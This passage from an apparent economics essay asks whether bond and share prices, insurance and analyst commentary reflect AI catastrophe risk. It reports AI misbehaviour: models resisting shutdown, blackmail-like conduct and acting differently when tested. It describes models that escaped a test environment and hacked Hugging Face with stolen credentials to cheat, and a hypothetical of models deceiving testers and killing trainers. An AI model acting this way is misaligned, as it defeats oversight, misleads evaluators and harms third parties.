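The level of yields counts against confident forecasts of extinction or explosive growth. If the ten-year real yield started at 3% and investors gave extinction within the decade a 50% chance, the yield would rise to about 10%. A 50% chance that a decade of 30% growth starts now would raise it to about 9%. Actual yields of about 3% are hard to reconcile with either belief, unless AI also gives people a very strong new reason to save. A 5% chance of either outcome would barely show in yields.

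The same ambiguity affects anyone who trades on the idea. The quoted price of the thirty-year TIPS that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 had fallen about a tenth by August. A trader who bet against that bond out of fear of AI would have made money without learning whether the fear was justified.

### Bond yields around model releases

An event study measures how prices change around many dated pieces of news, which avoids having to explain the level of yields. Unrelated news tends to average out across the dates. Andrews and Farboodi applied the method to 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose bonds over shares because a Treasury bond's payments don't depend on any company's profits.

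The study tracked bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each AI model release, then repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 days before the release. Some outsiders test models early, so news may have leaked, but the early fall could also mean that something else moved yields.

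Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Within the 15-day window, changes in the forecast matched changes in the ten-year TIPS yield fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the longer window the correlation was 0.22, which could easily be chance.

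With only 30 events, there is a serious risk that the result is due to chance. In a permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each calendar year, and counted how often these produced a change as extreme as the real one. In a time-shift test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values from both tests, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A low p-value means that a change this large would rarely occur if releases had no effect.

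| Releases | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time-shift, ±15 days | Time-shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed it back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result is suggestive but somewhat fragile. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse might have moved bonds regardless of the release. Removing any single date changes the result little. Removing two or three never reverses its direction, but some combinations make it statistically insignificant. For longer maturities, the result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

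Bond yields fell around AI model releases, whereas a growing fear of extinction or a growing hope of explosive growth would have raised them. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money loses its value) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so the chance must have started at 2.9% a year or more, or at least one in four per decade. Few bond traders can have believed that in 2022, and it would be even stranger for them to think an extreme outcome less likely each time AI improved faster than forecasters expected.

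Extinction risk cancels out of the price ratio of an ordinary Treasury bond to a TIPS with the same maturity date. That ratio rose around the releases for maturities of nine years or more, though the rise was only marginally statistically significant. Something other than the chance of extinction or total abundance must have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

Yields could also fall while growth prospects improve. Workers worried about their wages may buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's model, and so may rich households that save most of what they gain from AI. PIMCO cites the study as evidence of such demand. Faster growth could also lower yields by making the US government more likely to repay its debts. The cost of insuring against a US default should then have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it.

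Falling yields could also reflect a growing fear of disasters that people survive. That fear should also lower share prices, but the S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no more than on random dates. The savings explanations therefore fit the evidence somewhat better.

A follow-up study weakens all of these explanations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 models released from late 2022 to August 2025, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, so the effect across all 47 was roughly zero. The study also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it away, which contradicts the most striking part of the earlier result.

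Yields rose around releases of open models, which some safety researchers consider especially dangerous because nobody can withdraw them or repair their safeguards. The rise does not show that bond investors agree. Open models also spread the gains from AI to more companies, and may lead those companies to borrow and build computing centres of their own, which would raise yields too. The rise was less robust than the fall around closed releases, and open and closed developers may have released models at different times in the economic cycle. Neither study covers any model from 2026.

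### Why comparing shares reveals so little

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether shares that rise and fall with news about one kind of AI risk earn higher average returns than other shares. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI and risk published between 2016 and 2025, used software to group them into topics, and matched the topics to seven kinds of risk.

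Only news labelled "misinformation" had a reliable effect on returns. Shares that rose most with this news earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares at the other end, after adjustment for other known influences. The label is misleading because the news came mostly from stories about regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen suggests that investors were rewarded for bearing uncertainty about policy. News about malicious use had no reliable effect. The category for unsafe AI systems, the one closest to loss of control, was not tested because the matching software gave it no weight in any topic.

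Including that category would have shown little about extinction risk, which barely affects the relative prices of shares. Shen's method suits dangers that hurt some companies more than others.

### Anthropic's shares and the public warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 would have been a good event to study, but the company had no public share price until ten weeks later. Alphabet and Amazon owned stakes in Anthropic, but they earn most of their money elsewhere, so a fall in its value would be hard to see in their share prices.

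Even a clear fall in prices could have reflected either fear of an AI catastrophe or fear of a ban or delayed listing. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation by promising a bill to ban superintelligence, and the investor David Sacks said the listing must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. A ban or a long delay would cost shareholders money even if AI were safe.

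The prospectus of 26 October is no easier to use as evidence. It included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside Anthropic's losses, revenue and infrastructure commitments, and a buyer who changed their mind that day could have been reacting to any of these. The warning was also not new, since Dario Amodei had signed a public statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Prices respond to new information, and most investors learned little about this risk from the filing.

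Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.92, according to Chittum (2026) in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*.

Buyers had heard the warnings by then and still paid more than the company asked. If they considered the danger, they expected the gains to outweigh it, but we can't tell from the price how much they would have paid without it. Anthropic's shares lost 13% between the opening trade and the close on their first day, and another 16% over the next three trading days. With swings this large, the price could include the 8% discount for a 10% chance of ruin in the first decade without anyone being able to detect it.

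The fall after the listing has ordinary explanations. Investors had turned against AI shares in general, and on the day Anthropic fell by nearly 7%, the Nasdaq Composite lost almost 1.5%. Chittum quotes a fund manager worried by an estimate that the company would need more than $600 billion of yearly revenue to earn an adequate return on its infrastructure commitments. Goldman Sachs expected revenue of about $52 billion in 2026. Newly listed shares are also volatile. Facebook's lost more than half their value within four months of its 2012 listing.

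Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company. When so few shares trade, pessimists may find it hard to borrow shares to bet against the company, so the price mostly reflects optimists' views.

### The sell-off after the Citrini scenario

In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a 7,000-word scenario, which it was careful not to call a forecast. In it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI and make record profits, but then the consumer economy starts to falter because those workers have lost their incomes. Shares in several companies named in the scenario, including DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*.

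IBM's shares fell 13% in the same week, but that followed an Anthropic announcement about old computer code. The two causes are hard to separate because both concerned businesses that AI might replace. Software shares were already a third below their recent peak, while the S&P 500 as a whole was almost where it had been at the end of 2025. Investors had moved money out of companies likely to lose business to AI and into those likely to gain from it.

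Many experts doubted the scenario. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a survey of finance professors on whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One respondent, Anil Kashyap, objected that large organisations could not possibly change as fast as the scenario assumed.

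The episode makes it hard to argue that investors ignore speculative stories about AI, because they sold shares in response to one that Citrini presented as hypothetical. Investors who believed Citrini could sell Mastercard and buy something else. Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience, but investors who believed it had nowhere better to put their money, because it named no company whose shares would do worse than the rest if everyone died. We should therefore expect different reactions even if investors took both stories equally seriously.

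### Insurance as another source of prices

Insurance could provide a more direct price for disasters that people survive. An insurer that charges $2 million a year to cover a $100 million loss presumably puts the yearly chance of that loss below 2%, since the premium also has to cover its costs and profit.

Such prices barely exist for AI catastrophes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover one, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Some insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI from ordinary business policies, which shows that they do not want the risk at the usual premium. These exclusions are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because they also apply to claims over a chatbot's bad advice or a copied picture.

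A lack of insurance capacity doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. The 2026 expert panel's 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 works out at about 4% a year. If every such event cost $100 billion, the average loss would be about $4 billion a year, which a large industry could afford. But insurers would need the whole $100 billion available every year. If the investors who provided it wanted an extra 5% a year for risking it, the premium would rise by $5 billion, to about $9 billion. That is more than twice the average loss, so anyone who inferred a probability from the premium alone would get more than twice the insurers' own estimate.

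Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but there are no past claims for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using two teams instead. One writes detailed scenarios of AI disasters, including how each would unfold and what might limit the damage. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, then gives each scenario a probability and a cost. The teams repeat the exercise, and decision-makers combine the results into a range of possible losses. Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to stay independent so that people who have just invented a vivid disaster don't also decide how likely it is.

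Insurers usually calculate the average yearly loss by multiplying the expected number of events per year by their average cost. A scenario that costs $50 billion and happens once a century adds $0.5 billion to that figure, while one that costs $2 trillion and happens once in a thousand years adds $2 billion. An insurer who relied on past claims would put both at zero, and would miss that the rarer event adds four times as much.

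Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. This gave insurers a precise event to price, but they did not have to sell cover at that price. The government bears part of any large terrorism loss because insurers withdrew cover after the attacks of 2001.

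The method would make estimates of AI losses more consistent, and it might calm some fears by showing how many unlikely steps a disaster requires. But its estimates are judgments, which become market prices only when an insurer risks its own money on them. It also omits any disaster that nobody has imagined, so it would probably underestimate total losses.

### Readings that fit the evidence

Investors may think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or may never have considered it. Prices look the same in both cases, but researchers could distinguish them by showing half of a group of fund managers the expert panel's forecasts and then asking the whole group to value the same long-term bond. Managers who had never considered the risk would lower their valuations after reading the forecasts, while those who had already judged the danger tiny would mostly keep theirs. Investors are unlikely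 to be ignoring AI in general after the Citrini episode, but they can follow it closely without ever thinking about extinction.

Investors may take the danger seriously but expect it to be years away. If they expect no danger for ten years and then a 10% chance of extinction over the following decade, real yields on bonds maturing within ten years would be no higher than usual, while the twenty-year real yield would rise by about 0.5 percentage points. If they expect the same danger in the next decade instead, the ten-year yield would rise by about one point and the twenty-year yield by about half a point. If the gap between these yields repeatedly widened or narrowed around news about AI safety, that would indicate how far off investors thought the danger was. A danger more than thirty years away would not affect the yield on any Treasury bond.

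Expected profits could also offset the effect of expected danger on AI share prices. They can't do so in the same way for bonds, because bondholders receive a fixed payment however rich AI makes its developers. The most useful evidence would be the market's reaction to a discovery that made AI safer without making it more capable or changing the rules for developers. If investors had been expecting both riches and danger, AI shares would rise and long-term real yields would fall.

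Some investors may believe in the danger but see no way to profit from it. Their personal finances would be better evidence of that belief than market prices are. They would likely hold fewer long-term bonds, borrow more at fixed rates and save less for retirement than colleagues of similar age and income. If they do this and yields still don't move, they control too little money to move bond prices. If they save for retirement like everyone else, they may not believe their own forecasts enough to act on them.

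## Why many analysts leave extinction out, and who does not

Market prices are weak evidence of what investors believe, but several investors have explained their reasoning in public. In September 2026, in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios reporters asked analysts and fund managers whether they worried about AI killing everyone, and most did not. Investors and critics of the AI industry have given five main reasons for ignoring the possibility. Some of these reasons justify leaving extinction out of a particular piece of work without showing that it is unlikely.

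### Clients do not ask about it

Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, told Axios that whether a company might end civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

Leaving extinction out is defensible for a credit analyst. S&P's ratings rank borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Extinction would stop every borrower from paying, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. An analyst with an hour to compare Alphabet's bonds with Microsoft's can reasonably spend it on debt and cash flow.

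The defence fails for disasters that people survive. If someone used a developer's model to make a pathogen that killed millions, lawsuits and government bans might leave that developer unable to pay its debts, while a water company could still pay its own. Credit analysts are supposed to look for such losses. Clients may not ask about a danger that analysts never bring up, so silence in meetings is poor evidence that the danger is unlikely. Before 2008, rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that could not withstand a nationwide fall in house prices, and most buyers accepted the ratings.

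### The danger is hypothetical

At Morningstar, Khan and Hawthorne advised investors to focus on commercial and financial risks, because they considered the scenarios of Coxon and Evan Hubinger purely hypothetical. Their examples of real risks include an OpenAI system's hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The clean-up is estimated to have cost OpenAI $7 million, and Khan and Hawthorne think Anthropic could face similar costs. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the broker Siebert, told Axios that he worried far more about operational failures than about the end of humanity.

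This ordering is hard to defend given the sums involved. At Anthropic's offer price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a chance of about one in 200,000 that the shares become worthless costs shareholders $7 million on average, as much as one such clean-up. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which is about ten thousand times higher. This comparison is rough because hacking incidents may recur and the survey question had no end date. But an investor who dismisses the 5% as a wild guess still needs a reason to put the chance below one in 200,000.

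Extinction is hypothetical, as every disaster is before it first happens, but some of the behaviour that researchers fear has already occurred on a small scale. Khan and Hawthorne note that Anthropic's prospectus describes models that tried to resist being shut down, behaved in ways resembling blackmail, or acted differently when they detected a test. The last of these concerns them because a dangerous model could pass its safety tests by behaving well only during testing. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that models had acted on their own, including three Anthropic models that carried out hacking.

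None of this is close to extinction. To cause extinction, a model that resists shutdown in a test would also need a goal that conflicts with human survival, the means to pursue it in the real world, and the ability to defeat everyone who tried to stop it. If analysts think that combination is extremely unlikely, they could publish a low probability for others to challenge. Readers can't tell from the word "hypothetical" whether Morningstar's analysts would put the chance at 5% or one in a million.

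### Nothing can be done about it

Axios concluded from its interviews that investors can do little about the end of civilization because existential risk is hard to hedge. Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager who has warned about AI since 2025, agrees that markets can't help. He called them "irrelevant" to the subject in a May 2025 television interview, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*.

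The premise is correct that no portfolio pays out after extinction. But this is true whether the chance of extinction is 0.001% or 50%, so it doesn't help an investor estimate that chance. It only justifies not buying a hedge. An investor still has to decide what to pay for the shares, and whether to give a developer money at all. Jones still took the danger seriously despite the lack of a hedge, and in the same interview he demanded that President Trump regulate AI.

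Many catastrophes would also leave investors alive. Jones called markets irrelevant when discussing the death of half of humanity, but about four billion people would survive that, and they would own assets, owe debts and need pensions.

Suppose a fund has 15% of its money in AI developers and the rest in other shares. A disaster involving AI cuts the value of the developers by 80% and of everything else by 30%, so the fund loses 37.5%. If it had put only 5% in AI developers, it would have lost 32.5%. Holding cash or other assets that keep their value would reduce the loss further. These numbers are invented, but managers routinely use such calculations to prepare for wars and recessions they can't predict.

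### Danger is good for sales

Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Axios that warnings could help AI companies. He argued that if models are powerful enough to threaten humanity, businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, including many that would otherwise have treated it as a luxury. Singh said that a company pitching to investors before a stock market listing would want this kind of attention.

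He is probably right about part of the demand. According to Veiga, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. A business that fears such an attack may well pay for an AI model that finds its weaknesses first. But no developer sells protection against extinction, and spending on security against hackers might not help customers if a system escaped everyone's control.

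Singh's argument is about revenue that arrives before a catastrophe, so an investor can accept it and still be frightened. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade lowered the company's value by 8%. If fear makes customers spend enough to raise each year's cash by 9%, the value returns to where it started. The argument may therefore explain why a frightened investor would buy the shares, but it requires customers to take the danger seriously and isn't evidence that the fear is mistaken.

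Fear of AI could also cost shareholders money. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and commentator, told Axios that opinion was "all over the map", and that some investors expected the talk of doom to persuade the White House to take a stake in Anthropic. If the government were given new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, existing shares would lose 10% of their value. If it paid the full market price, existing shareholders would lose nothing from the dilution itself. An investor who saw an even chance of the free transfer would pay 5% less today. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade would have a comparable effect, but the risk of a government stake is far easier to act on, because an investor can avoid that loss by owning companies that the government is unlikely to want.

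Ma (2026) reports in *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income* that Roubini, an economist, also expects the government to take over a fraction of the large technology companies. His reason is AI's effect on work, so the government could take a stake even if nobody in Washington worried about extinction. In Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), a recorded call with clients, the hedge fund's co-chief investment officer, Greg Jensen, said that more capable models bring greater safety risks and so strengthen the case for regulation. He also listed regulation among the threats to developers' revenue growth, along with slow adoption and competition from cheaper models.

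### The warnings are self-serving

Sceptics suspect developers of exaggerating the danger for commercial reasons, but disagree about the purpose. Khan and Hawthorne mention the accusation that frontier developers spread fear to obtain favourable rules and overwhelm smaller competitors with legal costs. Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that developers want to avoid rules, and that they talk about the end of civilization to distract politicians from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

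Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In March 2023, while politicians were still negotiating the law, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the law. He contrasts the AI industry with the tobacco industry, which asked for more research whenever scientists found harm, and the nuclear industry, which always played down the chance of an accident.

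This sequence suggests that developers benefited from the warnings, but not that they invented them. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suspects that executives saw how well the story worked. Developers may also have kept training because one that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The contrast with tobacco and nuclear power can support the opposite conclusion, because if companies normally deny that their products are dangerous, executives who announce the danger may believe in it.

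Suppose the sceptics are right about the motive, and a developer would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning then gives no evidence either way, so an investor should return to whatever probability seemed reasonable before hearing it, and has no reason to go lower. Other evidence remains, such as the 2023 survey, which reached researchers far beyond the few companies that sell frontier models.

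Some people also warn of the risk after leaving the industry. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. He wants developers to slow their largest training runs. Former employees can have reputations to build and causes to promote, but they don't gain from a higher share price the way a chief executive does.

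People who deny the danger can also have a financial interest. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejected the ten-year extinction warnings in September 2026 and said that doomsday talk should not be a reason for new rules, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Nvidia makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres, so rules that slowed AI development would hurt its sales. An investor who discounts Dario Amodei's statements because he sells AI should discount Huang's for the same reason. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, accept that developers may have selfish reasons for their warnings but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

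### What a career in finance rewards

Fund managers also have a personal reason to ignore extinction, though they are unlikely to mention it in an interview. Clients compare them with an index every year, and often every quarter. Suppose AI shares make up 20% of the index and return 40% in a year, while all other shares return 10%. The index gains 16%, but a manager who refuses to own AI shares gains only 10% and has to explain the gap. After three such years the index is up 56% and the manager 33%, and many clients will have left.

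Suppose this manager was right to worry, and AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within the decade. There would still be a 97% chance that everyone survived those three years, and the manager would then look wrong. If the catastrophe did happen, no clients would be left to credit the manager for predicting it. Avoiding AI shares would not have saved their money either, so even a manager who cares only about clients has little financial reason to avoid them.

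The risk of standing alone affects ordinary investments too. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model in which managers who care about their reputations copy one another, even when their own information suggests a different choice. A manager who loses money alone looks incompetent, but can blame the market if everyone else loses money too.

Sell-side analysts have an even shorter horizon. If the chance of extinction is 10% per decade, it is about 1% over the twelve months covered by a typical price target, and most analysts would accept an error of 1% in their targets. Clients are also unlikely to object if extinction is left out. But the short horizon doesn't justify ignoring it, because a share's price in a year will depend on cash expected long after that.

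An investor who correctly predicts a survivable disaster can get rich, but only if they can hold their bet until the disaster happens. Michael Burry, the fund manager whose story Michael Lewis told in *The Big Short*, began betting against American mortgage bonds in 2005. Some of his clients tried to withdraw their money before the bet paid off two years later, and he had to restrict withdrawals to keep the bet in place. A manager who prepares for an AI-made pandemic could have to wait much longer.

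Given these incentives, most analysts would leave extinction out of their reports whether or not they thought the risk was real. So the absence of extinction from research notes is weak evidence that analysts have examined the risk and found it small.

### The investors who worry in public

Some well-known investors speak about AI in alarming terms, though often about a danger other than extinction. Ray Dalio, the founder of Bridgewater, said in September 2026 that optimists and doomers were both right about AI. According to *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026), the doom he described was a bubble with devastating effects on many people, along with growing inequality.

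Burry does fear for humanity. That month he hoped for a market crash that would stop the "Skynet IPO", his name for the listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, after the AI that attacks people in the *Terminator* films. IBTimes UK's *Big Short's Michael Burry Hopes Markets Crash to Stop 'Skynet IPO'* (2026) reported that he thought AI companies could do far worse damage than losing trillions of dollars. But Tully (2026) reported that in May he had already predicted a sharp reversal of the Nasdaq 100 and compared the market to the last months of the dot-com bubble. He expected a crash because shares were expensive, and he saw the danger to humanity as a reason to welcome one.

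Jones has made the most sustained effort to warn the public. His firm, Tudor Investment, runs a $16 billion hedge fund, according to Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025). In his May 2025 television interview, he described a small technology conference where participants debated whether AI had a 10% chance of killing half of humanity within twenty years. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025) reports that all four AI developers on a panel there agreed that it did, but in the unofficial transcript Jones recalled that "the vast majority of the room" disagreed. The 10% figure was not Jones's own forecast, though many people now associate it with him.

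A month later, Jones (2025) retold the story in *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk*, mentioning the four developers but leaving out the other people in the room. He compared AI to the financial disasters of his career, from the crash of 1987 to the crisis of 2008. He argued that each happened because someone took money for a promise whose possible cost they did not understand. He thought Congress was about to make the same mistake with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He also asked for safety talks with China, although he considered terrorists and other groups a far more likely source of catastrophe than the Chinese government. By September 2026 he was comparing the arrival of AI to waiting for a category 6 hurricane, which is above the top of the official scale.

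Jones's own investments look quite different. In May 2026 he said that he had recently bought more AI shares and expected the boom to last another year or two, according to investingLive (2026). *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code* (Jain, 2026) quotes his estimate that the boom was 50 or 60% complete. He also warned that the eventual fall could be "breathtaking", but he was thinking of the fall in technology shares after their peak in 2000.

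Jones could make these purchases and still believe his warnings. A 10% chance over twenty years amounts to about 1% over two years. If he expected AI shares to gain 20% in those two years, a 1% chance of losing everything would reduce his expected gain only to about 19%. Someone who thought the danger was nonsense would make almost the same trade, so we can't judge his sincerity from his portfolio.

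Greg Jensen has even closer ties to the developers. He invested early in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026). On a Bloomberg podcast on 11 September 2026, he compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic spread worldwide. He expected governments to do nothing until AI started killing people, and thought slowing the industry might be the best strategy.

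In *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*, McIntyre (2026) quotes Jensen as arguing that if people can build an intelligence that is smarter than they are and pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically". Jensen reaches this conclusion too quickly, because much of the dispute among researchers is about whether such a system would have its own goals, and those goals might not require anyone to die. Jensen also said that the people who created a deadly AI might be able to stop it.

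He also offered a scenario, which the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026) reported in more detail. In it, AI models learn to deceive their testers in order to pass. One model eventually tires of the deception and concludes that killing its trainers would be simpler. Jensen saw the attack on Hugging Face as an early sign of how AI might get out of control. To discourage such behaviour, he suggested making developers liable for crimes their AI programs commit.

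At the same time, he is making Bridgewater more dependent on AI. He runs its AI laboratory and a fund that combines AI models with human investors. He said the humans still have more influence and perform better, but he expected AI to clearly outperform all of them within a few years. His investments give the warning some credibility, since a slowdown or new liability would probably reduce the value of the companies he backed. Like Jones, he asks the government to deal with the danger while continuing to invest in AI.

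Burry and Jensen disagree about whether a fall in share prices would make anyone safer. Burry hopes a crash would keep developers from raising money. In a note on the AI spending race, Jensen wrote that a lower share price would not be enough, and that the companies would stop only if they no longer believed they could reach their goal. Jensen's claim is more plausible for Alphabet, which can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, than for OpenAI, which still depends on outside investors. By July 2026, though, Jensen was warning that frontier developers would soon run short of capital.

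## How analysts turn safety failures into ordinary business risks

Analysts can leave extinction out of a valuation, but they can't ignore AI misbehavior, because some incidents already cost developers money. Harrison Rolfes, who covers Anthropic for PitchBook, discussed this risk in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the company's listing. He considers rogue AI a real investment risk but treats it as an operational risk, the kind that arises when a company's own systems or procedures fail. He thinks the risk grows as customers give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, more freedom and more access to real computer systems.

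### From a misbehaving model to a lower valuation

Rolfes named five ways in which such a failure can reach investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. An analyst then has to work out how each would change the cash forecast. Suppose a developer will produce $30 billion of cash next year and 6% more each year after that. At the 12% discount rate used in Rolfes's *Anthropic* (2026), a PitchBook research note, the developer is worth 30/(0.12 − 0.06), or $500 billion. The table shows how five invented consequences of an incident would each change that value on their own.

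| Consequence | Change in the forecast | New value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | One payment of $10 billion now | $490 billion | 2% |
| Higher security costs | $1 billion less cash next year, rising 6% a year | $483 billion | 3% |
| Tighter regulation | Bans remove 5% of all cash | $475 billion | 5% |
| Slower releases | All cash arrives a year late | $446 billion | 11% |
| Lost trust | Growth falls from 6% to 5% | $429 billion | 14% |

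A $10 billion legal bill would cost shareholders only a seventh as much as a permanent fall of one percentage point in growth, so an analyst who hears about a safety incident will first ask whether customers are leaving.

Mark Malek of Siebert thinks an AI failure would affect a portfolio in much the same way as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which he cited to Axios as a precedent. In July of that year, CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, but most customers stayed and the shares recovered within a year.

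### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI failure of this kind became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face. Two models had escaped from a test environment that should have isolated them. They broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI later found that its agents had also breached four other services.

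Khan and Hawthorne of Morningstar put the clean-up cost at about $7 million, the same figure as an August estimate in Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on the investigation. Its AI tools had searched more than 7 billion log entries to find out what the agents had done. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this computing time was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. The middle figure of $7 million is about $2.30 per GPU hour.

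That estimate covers only computing time up to early August. It leaves out wages, lawyers, new security measures and any losses at Hugging Face. It may overstate what OpenAI spent, since the company could have taken the chips from its own research. That would have slowed the research, and an OpenAI engineer confirmed that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. If OpenAI had instead sold the computing that cost it $7 million to customers at its reported margin of 70%, it would have received about $23 million in revenue.

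Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and the full record of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

Khan and Hawthorne warned on 12 November that the bill could have been much higher if Hugging Face had taken legal action. California sued OpenAI four days later. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public, and of making deceptive promises about safety. He asked the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*,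 2026). OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Adding up clean-up bills will not produce an alarming total. If all 80 incidents had cost $7 million each, the total would be $560 million, or 0.04% of the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December. In September, it had hoped for a valuation $150 billion higher. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) links the reduction to investors' concerns about OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash. Nobody has measured whether the hack contributed, but if it explained 1% of the reduction, it cost OpenAI's owners $1.5 billion, more than 200 times the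 $7 million clean-up estimate.

A cheap incident can also show that an expensive one is more likely than people thought. An investor might put the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at OpenAI at 1%, then raise it to 2% after learning that two models had escaped from a test. That adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, even though the escape itself cost only a few million. Aviation regulators investigate near misses for the same reason.

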